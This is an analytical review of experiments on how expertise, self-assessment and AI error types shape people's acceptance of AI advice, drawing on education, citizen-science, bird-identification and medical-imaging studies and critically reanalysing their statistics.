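People who know a task well may recognise an AI's mistake without any experience of the system, but they may also trust their own judgement too much and reject advice that would have helped. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research in which novices followed bad advice and experts discounted good advice. In one case, professional forecasters gave less weight to an algorithm than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result. Whether expertise helps overall depends on how often the advice is right and how researchers define expertise.

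### Trained tutors and lay participants

In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people from the survey platform Prolific to judge whether tutors' messages were effective praise, for instance by praising effort rather than ability. Everyone read guidelines on praise and then judged five sets of 20 messages, one unaided and four with advice from the language model GPT-4. The researchers chose the messages so that the advice was right on 16 of the 20 in each set. They made sure that the first five suggestions were right so that people wouldn't lose confidence in the AI early on.

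The researchers report that lay participants were more accurate overall than experts (74.7% against 71.2%), even though they erred more often on messages the AI got wrong (74.4% against 66.0%). These averages include the set without AI, where participants had no advice to follow. The next table shows that set separately from the average of the other four.

| | Tutors alone | Tutors with AI | Lay participants alone | Lay participants with AI |
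|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 69.6% | 71.6% | 71.4% | 75.5% |
| Errors on messages the AI got right | 25.1% | 18.1% | 22.3% | 10.8% |
| Errors on messages the AI got wrong | 51.6% | 69.6% | 53.6% | 79.6% |

Without the AI, the tutors did no better than the lay participants, which weakens the "paradox of expertise" in the paper's subtitle. Training as a tutor may not help much in applying guidelines that everyone has just read. The tutors were also 17 years younger on average, so the groups differed in more than their training.

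The AI raised accuracy by about 2 points for tutors and 4 for lay participants, but the interaction between AI assistance and group was not significant (p = 0.341), so the results also don't establish that the AI helped tutors less. The test seems to have treated each person's five scores as coming from five different people. That makes it less sensitive than comparing each person with themselves, so it could have missed a real difference.

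The evidence that tutors followed the AI less is stronger. In three of the four AI sets, they made significantly fewer errors than lay participants when the AI was wrong and significantly more when it was right. The exception was the set in which the AI explained its answer only in writing. Written explanations made people follow both correct and wrong advice more often, without significantly changing their accuracy.

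Without the AI's advice, both groups misjudged more than half of the messages that the AI got wrong, so most of what the researchers count as over-reliance would have happened anyway. Wrong advice raised the error rate on these messages by 18 percentage points for tutors and 26 for lay participants. For every 100 messages, the AI corrected about 6 of the tutors' errors and caused 4, and it corrected about 9 of the lay participants' errors and caused 5.

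These rates also suggest that, if people didn't adjust to a better or worse AI, the tutors' caution would put them ahead only when the AI was right less than about 58% of the time. Both groups would do better without an AI that inaccurate, because it needs to be right about 70% of the time to help either of them.

### Grouping people by measured skill

Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) measured skill directly in an older experiment, reported in *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*. They recruited 58 players of Stall Catchers, an online game in which volunteers help with Alzheimer's research by watching videos of blood vessels in mouse brains and deciding whether the blood is flowing or has stalled.

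The players judged 40 videos alone, practised with a simulated AI on another 40, and then judged a final 40 with its suggestions but without feedback. The AI was right on 75% of the videos. The researchers divided the players into three groups by their accuracy when judging alone. The last two columns of the table show the share of correct and wrong suggestions that each group followed, calculated from the published agreement figures.

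| Skill | Players | Alone | With AI | Followed correct advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 16 | 51% | 67% | 77% | 64% |
| Middle | 33 | 68% | 74% | 77% | 40% |
| High | 9 | 88% | 88% | 91% | 20% |

The most skilled players followed more of the correct advice and less of the wrong advice, whereas Chen and colleagues' tutors followed less of both. Skilled players would show this pattern even if they never looked at the AI's advice. If a person and an AI make unrelated errors, a person who is right 88% of the time alone will agree with about 88% of the AI's correct answers and 12% of its wrong ones.

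Compared with that baseline, the AI raised agreement among the most skilled players by about 3 points when its advice was correct and about 8 points when it was wrong. Correct advice was three times as common, so the two effects roughly cancelled out. Among the least skilled players, agreement rose by about 26 points when the advice was correct and 15 when it was wrong. Wrong advice misled novices more than experts, but novices still gained far more from the AI.

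The most skilled players did not improve, but they had little to gain from the advice. According to Meyer and Kuchar's formula for yes-or-no advice, someone who is right 88% of the time can reach at most about 90% when working with an independent AI that is right 75% of the time. There were also only nine of these players, too few to detect such a small gain.

Grouping people by a single test can exaggerate how much the weakest improve, because some of them were unlucky on that test and would do better on the next one anyway. This probably explains little of the improvement here, since the least skilled group scored 53% in an earlier practice round, close to the 51% that the researchers used to classify them.

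### Why overall accuracy is too coarse

The AI that Inkpen and colleagues simulated came in three versions, which were all right on 75% of the videos but made different kinds of errors:

| Version | Right on flowing vessels | Right on stalled vessels | Middle group alone | Middle group with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 75% | 75% | 66% | 70% |
| Rarely reports a stall | 95% | 55% | 68% | 72% |
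| Readily reports a stall | 55% | 95% | 70% | 80% |

On their own, players recognised 75% of flowing vessels but only 57% of stalled ones. The version that readily reported stalls was therefore more accurate on the type of vessel that players more often got wrong. Its errors were mostly on flowing vessels, where players had a better chance of noticing them.

The size of this advantage follows from the players' averages. Working alone, a player with those averages would get between 13 and 14 of the 40 videos wrong. The version that readily reports stalls would give the right answer on about 11 of those videos, and the version that rarely reports stalls would do so on about 9.5. Each version also gives ten wrong suggestions. The player alone would be right on about 7.3 of the ten videos the first version gets wrong, and on about 5.9 of the ten the second gets wrong.

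Players agreed with 32% of the wrong suggestions from the version that readily reported stalls and 52% from the version that rarely did, a significant difference. The effect on accuracy is less certain. Across all 58 players, accuracy did not differ significantly between the versions. In the middle group, only the version that readily reported stalls improved accuracy significantly, and only eight people in that group used it. The reported difference between versions in that group (p = 0.043) comes from a test that pools the rounds with and without AI, so it doesn't compare the improvements.

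Overall accuracy also depends on the mix of cases. The experiment used equal numbers of flowing and stalled vessels, but players of the ordinary game see four times as many flowing vessels as stalled ones. With that mix, the version that readily reports stalls would be right 63% of the time, and the version that rarely reports them would be right 87% of the time. Someone choosing by overall accuracy would pick the second version, even though its errors are harder for players to catch.

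Few players worked out which type of error their AI made more often. Of the 33 who used one of the uneven versions and answered a question about this, nine answered correctly and 21 thought it made both types equally often. Their knowledge of blood vessels could still help them reject a wrong suggestion, so task expertise can partly make up for unfamiliarity with the system.

### When people overestimate themselves

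Task expertise is less useful to people who don't know how skilled they are. Of the 11 players whose accuracy fell with the AI, ten rated their own performance as equal to or better than the AI's. Of the 30 who improved, 16 rated the AI's performance higher than their own. The players gave these ratings afterwards, so their results could have influenced the ratings rather than the other way around.

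*Knowing About Knowing* studied self-assessment in more detail, using logical-reasoning questions with four options. Its 249 participants answered six questions alone, saw advice from an AI that was right on four of them, and answered them again. They then estimated how many of their final answers were right.

| Estimate of own score | Final accuracy | Switched after disagreement | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
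| Too low | 72% | 50% | 65% | 67% |
| Accurate | 61% | 53% | 58% | 41% |
| Too high | 45% | 32% | 27% | 27% |

People who overestimated their scores switched to the AI's answer less often and accepted much less of the correct advice that could have fixed their mistakes (RAIR). They also had the lowest RSR, so rejecting the AI more often didn't protect them from its wrong advice. However, the AI gave only two wrong answers in the six questions, so each person's RSR is based on at most two decisions.

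The study presents this as evidence that overestimating oneself leads to under-reliance. But it compares people's estimates with their scores after the advice, so rejecting good advice can itself make someone count as an overestimator. Suppose two people each guess that they got four answers right. One accepts a correct suggestion and scores four, so the guess is accurate. The other rejects it and scores three, which counts as overestimating. They had the same opinion of themselves and differed only in how they used the advice. Collecting the estimates before giving the advice would have avoided this problem.

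Some participants then took the tutorial that Liu later reanalysed, which showed them their mistakes on four questions. On the next six questions, the final accuracy of those who had underestimated themselves fell from 73% to 55%. The overestimators' accuracy rose from 46% to 51%, but not significantly. The study suggests that the tutorial may have made the underestimators too sure of themselves, or less willing to rely on the AI after seeing its errors.

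That may be true, but both groups also moved towards the overall average of 57%. Some such movement is likely whenever researchers select people partly for unusually high or low scores. The study compared these people with their own earlier results instead of with similar people who hadn't taken the tutorial, so it can't separate the tutorial's effect from chance.

### Delegating inside and outside one's own field

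Many people use the same AI for work they know well and work they don't. *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration* (Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju, 2024) simulated this with 611 participants, who used sunshine, temperature and wind to predict how much water two fictional crops needed. For one crop, they received a hint that wind mattered most and temperature not at all. For the other, they had to work out the relationship themselves.

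Participants studied the AI's record on both crops and practised with feedback. They then made ten more predictions for each crop and chose whether to replace each one with the AI's, which they couldn't see before choosing. Some worked with an AI that was as good as possible on both crops, and others with one that was good on only one.

If the AI's accuracy on one crop is held constant, its record on the other shouldn't affect whether people use it for the first. The researchers call this choice independence and tested it in two settings. In the steady setting, random variation shifted every result slightly, and a faulty AI was far off about half of the time. In the erratic setting, random variation shifted results rarely but by a large amount, and a faulty AI was moderately wrong every time. The table shows how often people delegated predictions that the AI was good at.

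| Crop and setting | AI also good at the other crop | AI poor at the other crop |
|---|---|---|
| With hint, steady | 46% | 35% |
| With hint, erratic | 52% | 41% |
| Without hint, steady | 78% | 73% |
| Without hint, erratic | 71% | 82% |

When people had the hint, errors on the other crop made them delegate less in both settings. Without the hint, these errors made no significant difference in the steady setting but increased delegation in the erratic one, an increase the researchers hadn't expected. Perhaps seeing the AI fail at the easier crop made its success with the harder one stand out, but the experiment didn't test this.

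People with the hint also made too many predictions themselves, so in this case knowing something about the task did make them reject good help. They were typically off by 8 or 9 units on that crop, compared with 2 or 3 for the AI at its best, but they delegated only about half of the time even when the AI was good at both crops.

The hint was more useful when the AI was poor at the crop the hint covered. In that case, people who were more accurate than the AI delegated only 10% to 20% of their predictions, while those who were less accurate still delegated about 55%. On the crop without a hint, people delegated less to a faulty AI whether or not they could do better themselves. A little expertise therefore helped people compare themselves with the AI, but also made them more reluctant to delegate.

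A decision rule learned in a few minutes provides very limited expertise. Still, everyone received the rule for only one of the crops, so differences between people can't explain the results. But that crop was also the easier one, so the experiment can't separate the effect of knowing more from the effect of having an easier task.

### Advice that novices cannot check

In *Mitigating knowledge imbalance in AI-advised decision-making through collaborative user involvement*, Gomez, Unberath and Huang (2023) studied 28 novices, who could name fewer than one in five birds in a preliminary test. The participants then saw 24 photographs of birds and said whether they agreed with an AI's identification of each one. The AI was right on 15.

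The researchers tested whether giving novices a larger role would help. In one version of the task, participants asked the AI for its answer. In another, they first described features of the bird, such as the colour of its wings. In a third, the AI also suggested which features to describe. The AI's answers were the same whatever participants entered.

Participants agreed with 34% of the AI's bird identifications when they simply asked for them, 50% when they described the bird first, and 48% when the AI also suggested features. Describing the bird made the AI's advice more persuasive but didn't help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. They accepted 51% of correct identifications and 49% of wrong ones without suggested features, and 47% and 50% with them. They also decided faster and felt more like part of a team.

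These participants rated their familiarity with AI at 4.1 out of 5 on average, but this evidently did not make up for knowing little about birds. The study had no experts to compare them with, and it counted "not sure" as disagreement. Participants answered "not sure" in more than half of the 672 trials and rejected an identification outright in only five. Much of the apparent under-reliance was therefore uncertainty.

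Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, compared experts and non-experts in a study where 136 people identified birds with an AI whose explanations were sometimes wrong. An explanation can be wrong even when the answer is right, for example if the AI names the correct species but describes markings the bird doesn't have. An experienced birdwatcher can notice the mismatch and still recognise the bird. A novice has little else to go on and may reject a correct answer because of a bad explanation, or accept a wrong one because the explanation sounds convincing.

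*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reports that wrong explanations lowered accuracy in this experiment, particularly among non-experts. It also describes a later study by Spitzer and colleagues in which wrong explanations made people worse at classifying architectural styles, even after they stopped working with the AI. The harm to a novice who hopes to learn from an AI may therefore last beyond a single bad decision.

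Another way to study expertise is to change the material instead of the people. *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts* (Ford and Keane, 2022) showed 96 people an AI's classifications of handwritten digits, either in familiar numerals or in those of Kannada, a script used in southern India. Response times and judgments of whether the AI was correct differed greatly between the two scripts. This design avoids comparing tutors with survey workers, but it treats expertise as little more than being able to read the digits.

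### Measured skill, job title and self-rated expertise

The experiments disagree about experts partly because they use different definitions. Three of them can be set side by side, although they measure reliance in different ways:

| Comparison | Correct advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| More skilled people against less skilled (Inkpen and colleagues) | Followed more | Followed less |
| Trained tutors against lay participants (Chen and colleagues) | Followed less | Followed less |
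| People who overestimated their score against those who judged it accurately (*Knowing About Knowing*) | Followed less | Followed more |

Measured skill is a better guide than job title to whether someone can catch an AI's errors, as the tutors show. People with a professional title may also hold on to their own answers out of a sense of responsibility or professional pride, whether or not they are better at the task.

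Self-rated expertise mainly measures confidence, which can change how much people rely on AI without making their reliance more accurate. In an experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues, people made personal finance decisions with an AI that either advised them every time or withheld advice on some decisions at random. Withholding advice made self-rated experts more willing to accept the advice they did get, and tended to make others less willing.

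When the AI gave advice every time, self-rated experts accepted less of it as the experiment went on. They can't have been reacting to mistakes, because the advice was always appropriate and nobody learned how their decisions had turned out. The researchers attribute the decline to the effort of repeatedly comparing the AI's advice with the experts' own opinions. Because the advice was never wrong, the experiment can't show whether self-rated experts would have caught errors better than others.

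Many studies rely on self-ratings of expertise because they take only seconds to collect. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* measured expertise by asking people to rate their familiarity with assessing used-car prices from 1 to 5. A confident buyer who regularly overpays might answer 5, but a short pricing test without the AI would classify that buyer as a novice.

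## Medical studies of reader skill, case difficulty and wrong advice

Medical researchers can often measure expertise better with reader studies than with self-ratings. In these studies, clinicians of known experience judge past cases, such as mammograms, for which a biopsy or later scan has confirmed the right answer. They usually judge each case with and without a computer aid. Researchers can then measure each reader's skill, how many readers miss each case and whether the aid was right about it, and examine how the three combine.

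Disease is usually far more common in the study cases than in a clinic, and no patient depends on the answers, so readers may not behave as they would at work.

### Skilled readers and difficult cancers

Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, looked for an interaction between reader skill and case difficulty. They reanalysed a British trial in which 50 professionals, 30 of them radiologists, read 180 mammograms, 60 of which showed cancer, with and without computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious areas. The original researchers had found no significant effect of CAD on sensitivity or on specificity, the share of healthy women whom readers cleared.

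The reanalysis used the readings without CAD to measure difficulty and skill. The difficulty of a cancer, d, was the share of readers who missed it. A reader's discriminating ability, s, was:

s = sensitivity + specificity − 1

A reader who recalls women for further tests at random scores 0, and a perfect reader scores 1. A reader who caught 80% of the cancers and cleared 75% of the healthy women would score 0.55, close to the average of 0.57. The best reader scored 0.76.

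The researchers then fitted two logistic regressions, which estimate the log odds that a reader recalls a woman with cancer. One used the readings without CAD and the other used the readings with it. Each could draw on difficulty, ability, their squares and cubes, and products of the two. A stepwise procedure added a term only if it improved the fit by more than a set penalty for complexity. Both final models kept at least one product term, which lets the effect of difficulty depend on ability. The estimated impact of CAD is the difference between the two predictions:

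impact(d, s) = p_with(d, s) − p_without(d, s)

For a reader with an ability of 0.51 and a cancer that 28% of readers missed, CAD raised the estimated chance of recall from 66% to 75%. For the best reader and a cancer that half of the readers missed, it lowered the chance from 74% to 51%.

To check this pattern against the raw data, the researchers divided the readers at an ability of 0.65 and the cancers at a difficulty of 0.5:

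| Readers | Cancers | Change in sensitivity with CAD | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 less discriminating | 45 easier | +0.016 | 0.003 to 0.028 |
| 6 most discriminating | 15 harder | −0.145 | −0.257 to −0.034 |

If both results are right, the original trial found no average effect partly because CAD helped some readers and hindered others. But the researchers chose the dividing lines after seeing where the models showed gains and losses, so the confidence intervals understate the uncertainty. The loss is also based on small numbers, about 13 cancers in 90 readings, or roughly two per reader.

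Luck could explain much of that loss. Without CAD, the six best readers caught 36 of 89 difficult cancers (40%) and the others caught 193 of 659 (29%), not a significant difference. If the six were no better at these cancers and had done well by chance, they would have caught about 30% the next time, with or without CAD. That drop alone would account for about 10 of the 14.5 percentage points lost. Povyakalo and colleagues doubt this explanation because readers' ability was not significantly correlated with their sensitivity (p = 0.08). That is a weak reason to dismiss it, because the six did score higher on these cancers.

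It is also unclear whether wrong advice caused the loss. CAD correctly marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only 4 of the 15 harder ones, so missing marks may have reassured readers. However, when the researchers modelled the correctly marked cancers separately, the best reader's largest estimated loss was 43 points, compared with a largest loss of 16 points among the cancers CAD had missed. Direct comparisons of the groups showed no significant effect in either subset.

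*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) had tested more directly how readers perform when the software misses cancers. Twenty readers from the same trial judged 60 new cases with CAD. Thirty of the cases showed cancer, and the software had missed 20 of those (67%), compared with about 30% in the trial. The readers caught 52% of the cancers. Nineteen other readers judged the same cases without CAD and caught significantly more, and the gap was widest for cancers that the software had missed.

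The researchers added the second group only after seeing the first group's results, so they could not assign readers at random. But the first group included 12 radiologists and the second only six, so weaker qualifications are unlikely to explain why the readers with CAD did worse. Familiarity with the system may have contributed, because these readers had all used the software when it was finding most of the cancers, and the researchers had designed the new set to hide its decline. The chess players in Liu's reanalysis similarly kept following an AI after it got worse.

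### Experience and wrong advice

Dratsch and colleagues' 2023 mammography experiment is the best-known evidence that experience protects readers from wrong advice. In it, 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks, with suggestions from a simulated AI. The suggestions were all correct for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

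| Radiologists | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | About 80% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | About 80% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | About 80% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the AI was wrong. Across all 40 mammograms, they were right about 70% of the time, the same as someone who copied every AI suggestion. The inexperienced radiologists were right about 62% of the time.

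The radiologists always saw the AI's suggestions, so the experiment can't show how they would have rated the same mammograms alone. The very experienced radiologists may have been better at resisting wrong suggestions, or just better at rating mammograms. Correct suggestions would hide a difference in skill by giving everyone the answer. Without unaided ratings, the experiment also can't show how much of the large drops in accuracy came from the harm of wrong advice, how much from the loss of correct advice, and how much, if any, from a difference in difficulty between the two sets of mammograms.

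*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment that did include readings without AI. Nine readers checked 20 scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in the brain's arteries. The AI marked some harmless features as aneurysms, and the table shows how often readers rated the scans with these false marks as unremarkable.

| Readers | Without AI | With a false AI mark |
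|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

All three groups were about equally accurate unaided, so accuracy can't explain why they responded so differently to the false marks. This is clearer evidence that experience itself helps people resist wrong advice, although it comes from very few readers.

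Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, compared ten radiology residents in their first three years of training with ten in their fourth or fifth year, who had completed a rotation in breast imaging. The residents read 15 case reports instead of images. A language model wrote the reports, and two radiologists checked them. Each report included an AI estimate of cancer risk, which the researchers made wrong in half of the readings. The table shows how often residents chose the right next step, such as a biopsy or routine screening.

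| Residents and cases | AI estimate right | AI estimate wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Early-stage, all cases | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Advanced, all cases | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| Early-stage, malignant cases | 92% | 48% |
| Advanced, malignant cases | 88% | 96% |

Advanced residents could apparently tell right estimates from wrong ones. Their median confidence in the AI's estimate was 5 out of 5 when it was right and 1 when it was wrong, while the medians for early-stage residents were 4 and 3. The wrong estimates were off by at least 33 percentage points, so they should have been fairly easy to spot for someone who understood the report. The type of case did not significantly affect how often residents followed wrong estimates, but the study was too small to rule out a large effect.

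As in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, nobody judged the cases without AI, so the early-stage residents' drop from 77% to 45% doesn't measure how much harm the wrong estimates did.

Dusunceli Atman and colleagues also argue that residents can interpret a case correctly and still let the AI change their plan. When the AI was wrong, residents assigned the right category of suspicion in 93 of 150 readings. In about 18 of these (19.4%), their plan still matched the AI's mistake. The researchers describe these plans as changed, but they did not record the residents' plans before they saw the AI's estimate.

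They contrast this with the 4.3% of readings in which residents got the category wrong but the plan right, and conclude that plans are more vulnerable than categories. The 4.3% is inconsistent with their own totals. Residents chose the right plan in 101 readings, and at most 75 of those can also have had the right category. That leaves at least 26 readings, or 17%, with the wrong category and the right plan. The 18 readings are still concerning, because a correct interpretation does little for a patient who then gets the wrong treatment.

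### Time pressure and anchoring in pathology

Rosbach and colleagues added time pressure to their study of tumour-cell estimates. Each of the 28 pathology experts judged 20 images alone and again with AI, and each time half of the images had a ten-second countdown. The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells needed for a common type of DNA sequencing.

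In 38 of the 560 estimates with AI (7%), the participant had been on the correct side of the threshold alone but followed the AI to the wrong side. In another 29, following the AI corrected a mistake. Although harmful switches outnumbered helpful ones, AI support reduced the average distance from the true percentage.

The 7% is a share of all 560 estimates, including those where the AI was right or the participant was initially wrong, so the chance that wrong advice will overturn a right answer must be higher. But some participants would have crossed the threshold even without AI, because people rarely give exactly the same estimate twice. A second round without AI would have shown how many.

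Time pressure didn't change how often these reversals happened (19 of 280 estimates both with and without it), but it seemed to make them more serious. The average error in those cases was 27.8 percentage points under time pressure and 19.4 without it. There were too few cases to test this difference reliably.

The researchers also measured anchoring, the tendency for a number people have seen to pull their own estimate towards it. They used a regression to work out how much the final estimate depended on the participant's earlier estimate and on the AI's:

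| Condition | Weight on own earlier estimate | Weight on AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No time pressure | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Time pressure | 0.50 | 0.48 |

These weights probably overstate anchoring. If the AI is reasonably accurate, a person's careful second estimate will tend to be close to the AI's even if they never see it. Rushed estimates are also less consistent, which could lower the weight on the person's earlier estimate without any extra reliance on the AI.

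More experienced participants moved less towards the AI's estimates. On a scale from 0 to 1, the movement was 0.06 smaller for each step up through four levels of experience, from less than five years to more than 15. But the scale counts movement towards good and bad estimates alike, so it can't show whether experienced pathologists were better at recognising errors. People who were more confident in their AI-assisted answers had also moved further towards the AI, though agreeing with it may have made them more confident, rather than the other way around.

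### Reading cases with a high rate of cancer

A reader's willingness to flag a case as suspicious also depends on how common disease seems to be. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), three radiologists read 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. Two radiologists read each mammogram and discussed it if either had flagged it. They did this first without AI and then, six weeks later, with it.

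| Reading | Cancers caught | Healthy women cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% |
| Study radiologists without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Study radiologists with AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% |

The researchers think the study radiologists gradually noticed how many cancers there were and became quicker to flag a possible cancer. The AI, which was set up for ordinary screening, then shifted them back towards its own balance of missed cancers and false alarms. With AI, they missed 39 cancers they had caught before and caught 16 they had missed before.

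Overall accuracy still rose from 74% to 80%, because the radiologists raised many fewer false alarms. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many false alarms are worth accepting to find one more cancer. The AI round always came second, as in Taib and colleagues' study, so the order could have contributed to the change.

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues report that wrong AI results changed radiologists' minds more often when the signs of cancer were subtle, but their figures support this only for all changes of mind, including correct ones. With AI, the radiologists withdrew 46 of 202 alarms about distorted tissue, a subtle sign, and 17 of 215 about calcifications, which are easier to see. Only 10 of the 46 withdrawals for distorted tissue were mistakes, compared with 12 of the 17 for calcifications. To show that wrong advice misleads radiologists more often when signs are subtle, the researchers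 would need to compare these mistakes with the number of cancers that showed each sign.

### Experts who ignore correct advice

*Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) analysed four experiments with 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions. In each experiment, clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's advice and then made a final decision. The experiments covered knee scans, heart tracings (ECGs), spinal X-rays and endoscopy videos. Most of the data came from the endoscopy experiment, which had 274 clinicians. The X-ray experiment had only seven.

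The researchers measure self-anchoring bias, the tendency to keep a wrong answer despite correct advice, by comparing how often people kept their wrong answer with how often they accepted the correction. The value for all four experiments together was 2, meaning that people kept the wrong answer about twice as often as they corrected it. A similar measure compares how often people gave in to wrong advice with how often they resisted it. The table converts both measures into approximate rates for the two experiments that best allow a comparison by experience.

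| Group | Accepted correct advice after a wrong first answer | Gave in to wrong advice after a right first answer |
|---|---|---|
| ECG novices | 66% | 38% |
| ECG experts | 21% | 12% |
| Endoscopy trainees | 37% | 22% |
| Endoscopy specialists | 34% | 17% |

The ECG experts resisted wrong advice much better than the novices, but they also rejected about four-fifths of the advice that would have corrected their mistakes. The AI roughly doubled the novices' odds of being right but had no clear effect on the experts' odds (odds ratio 1.13, 95% CI 0.73 to 1.75). Trained tutors and the dermatology participants in Liu's reanalysis showed the same general caution.

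In endoscopy, specialists and trainees responded to advice in similar ways and benefited about equally. This result is a good reason not to assume that experts always resist AI more, because the experiment was much larger than the ECG one, which had only 21 participants. Campagner and colleagues also made many comparisons without correcting for the number of tests, and they say other researchers should check their findings before generalising from them.

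### Large studies of which radiologists benefit

In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) tested whether experience predicts which radiologists benefit from AI. They analysed data from 140 radiologists, who estimated the probability of 15 findings on chest X-rays with and without seeing an AI's estimates. The main measure was how far each estimate was from a reference probability, on a scale from 0 to 100.

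AI affected the radiologists differently. It reduced one radiologist's average error by 1.4 points and increased another's by 1.3. Without AI, the radiologists' average errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points. Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and experience with AI tools did not significantly predict which radiologists benefited, either separately or together. The estimates were too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect of experience.

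The result for experience with AI tools comes from one of the few direct tests of AI familiarity in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a trial in which wrong advice misled even physicians trained in AI literacy. General knowledge of AI may not much help someone who doesn't know when a particular system fails.

Unaided skill was also a poor predictor of how much radiologists benefited from AI. Yu and colleagues measured skill on one set of cases and benefit on another, a method called split sampling. This stops luck on one set from distorting both measures, as it may have done for the six best mammogram readers. When the researchers used the same cases for both, less skilled radiologists appeared to benefit significantly more (p < 0.001). With separate cases, the relationship was no longer significant.

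The AI's accuracy mattered much more. Radiologists' errors fell by 0.7 points on average when its probability was within 20 points of the reference, but rose by 16.8 points when it was more than 80 points off. The direction of the AI's error also mattered, as radiologists' errors fell by 2.7 points when its estimate was 20 to 40 points too low and rose by 2.9 when it was 20 to 40 points too high. An inaccurate estimate can apparently still help if it reduces a larger error in the opposite direction, as may have happened with the reassuring score of 35% on the doubtful mammogram.

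In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that AI predictions didn't improve professional radiologists' performance on average, but more information about the patient did. All four authors also worked on the study of 140 radiologists, so the two papers are not fully independent evidence.

They identify two mistakes in how radiologists combined the AI's predictions with their own judgement. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight, and they treated its predictions as independent of what they had seen themselves. Suppose a shadow puts the odds of disease at three to one, and the AI reaches the same conclusion from the same shadow. Someone who treats these as independent evidence will multiply the odds and get nine to one. If the AI has added nothing new, the right odds are still three to one.

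Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, hospitals should usually assign each case to either a radiologist or the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI help. This fits the signal detection benchmark, in which errors that people share with an AI reduce the gain from combining their judgements.

Radiologists' responses may also change as they get to know a system, which a single experiment can easily miss. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that detects blood clots in the lungs. At first, they rejected 30% of the scans the AI flagged as positive, but by the second year only 12%. Some radiologists still rejected about half of the flagged scans, while others accepted nearly all. The fall could reflect justified trust or growing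 complacency, and agreement rates alone can't show which.

### Why experience protects readers in some studies but not others

The results differ partly because the studies measured different things. Dratsch and colleagues compared radiologists on cases where the AI was wrong, whereas Yu and colleagues tested whether experience predicted the benefit from AI across all cases. Experienced people can lose less from wrong advice but also gain less from correct advice, so their overall benefit can be about the same as other people's, or smaller.

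Protection against the AI's worst errors would also have been hard to detect in the chest X-ray study, because these errors were so rare. Only 371 of more than 176,000 estimates involved an AI error of more than 80 points. Complete immunity to the harm from these errors would have lowered a radiologist's average error by less than 0.04 points. Protection against smaller, more common errors would have been easier to detect. In the experiments with simulated AI, researchers made the advice wrong on 20% to 50% of cases, so the ability to resist wrong advice had a large effect on the results.

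The studies also cover different ranges of experience. Residents who have completed a breast imaging rotation have learned a skill that many beginners haven't yet mastered. Half of the radiologists in the chest X-ray study had more than six years' experience, and a few extra years may add little to a fully trained reader's skill. Years of experience would then be a poor predictor of who can recognise an AI's errors, even if basic training matters a great deal.

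Skilled readers also have more right answers to lose. Suppose two readers each abandon a quarter of their right answers in cases where the advice is wrong. If one would have been right on 40% of those cases and the other on 20%, their accuracy falls by 10 and 5 percentage points respectively. The more skilled reader's loss is twice as large, even though both resisted the advice equally well. This could explain part of the loss among the best mammogram readers, if they really were better at finding difficult cancers.

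## Studies under realistic working conditions

Most experiments so far gave people one decision at a time and nothing else to do. At work, checking an AI's answer takes time that people need for other tasks, the AI's errors may be rare, and nobody may tell them when a decision was wrong. Under these conditions, people can miss an error they would catch in a laboratory, or notice it and leave it uncorrected.

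### Time pressure and the effort of correcting

Rieger and Manzey (2022), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, had people screen X-rays of luggage with a highly reliable aid, a less reliable one or none. Participants had either 4.5 or 9 seconds per image. Time pressure lowered performance whether or not people had an aid when the aid gave its advice before the inspection, but only among people without an aid when the advice came afterwards.

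The timing of the advice differed between two experiments, so this comparison is weaker evidence than one within a single experiment. Neither experiment showed any benefit from time pressure, which is slightly surprising because someone with a highly reliable aid and no time to look properly would do well to copy it. Instead, people mostly did worse with the aid than the aid did alone, as in the signal detection experiments.

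Evidence that time pressure makes people defer more to AI is mixed. In Rosbach and colleagues' study, pathologists abandoned correct estimates equally often with and without a countdown. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) describes experiments by Shaw and Nave in which people who consulted an AI that made mistakes became less accurate but more confident. Neither time pressure nor incentives eliminated this pattern.

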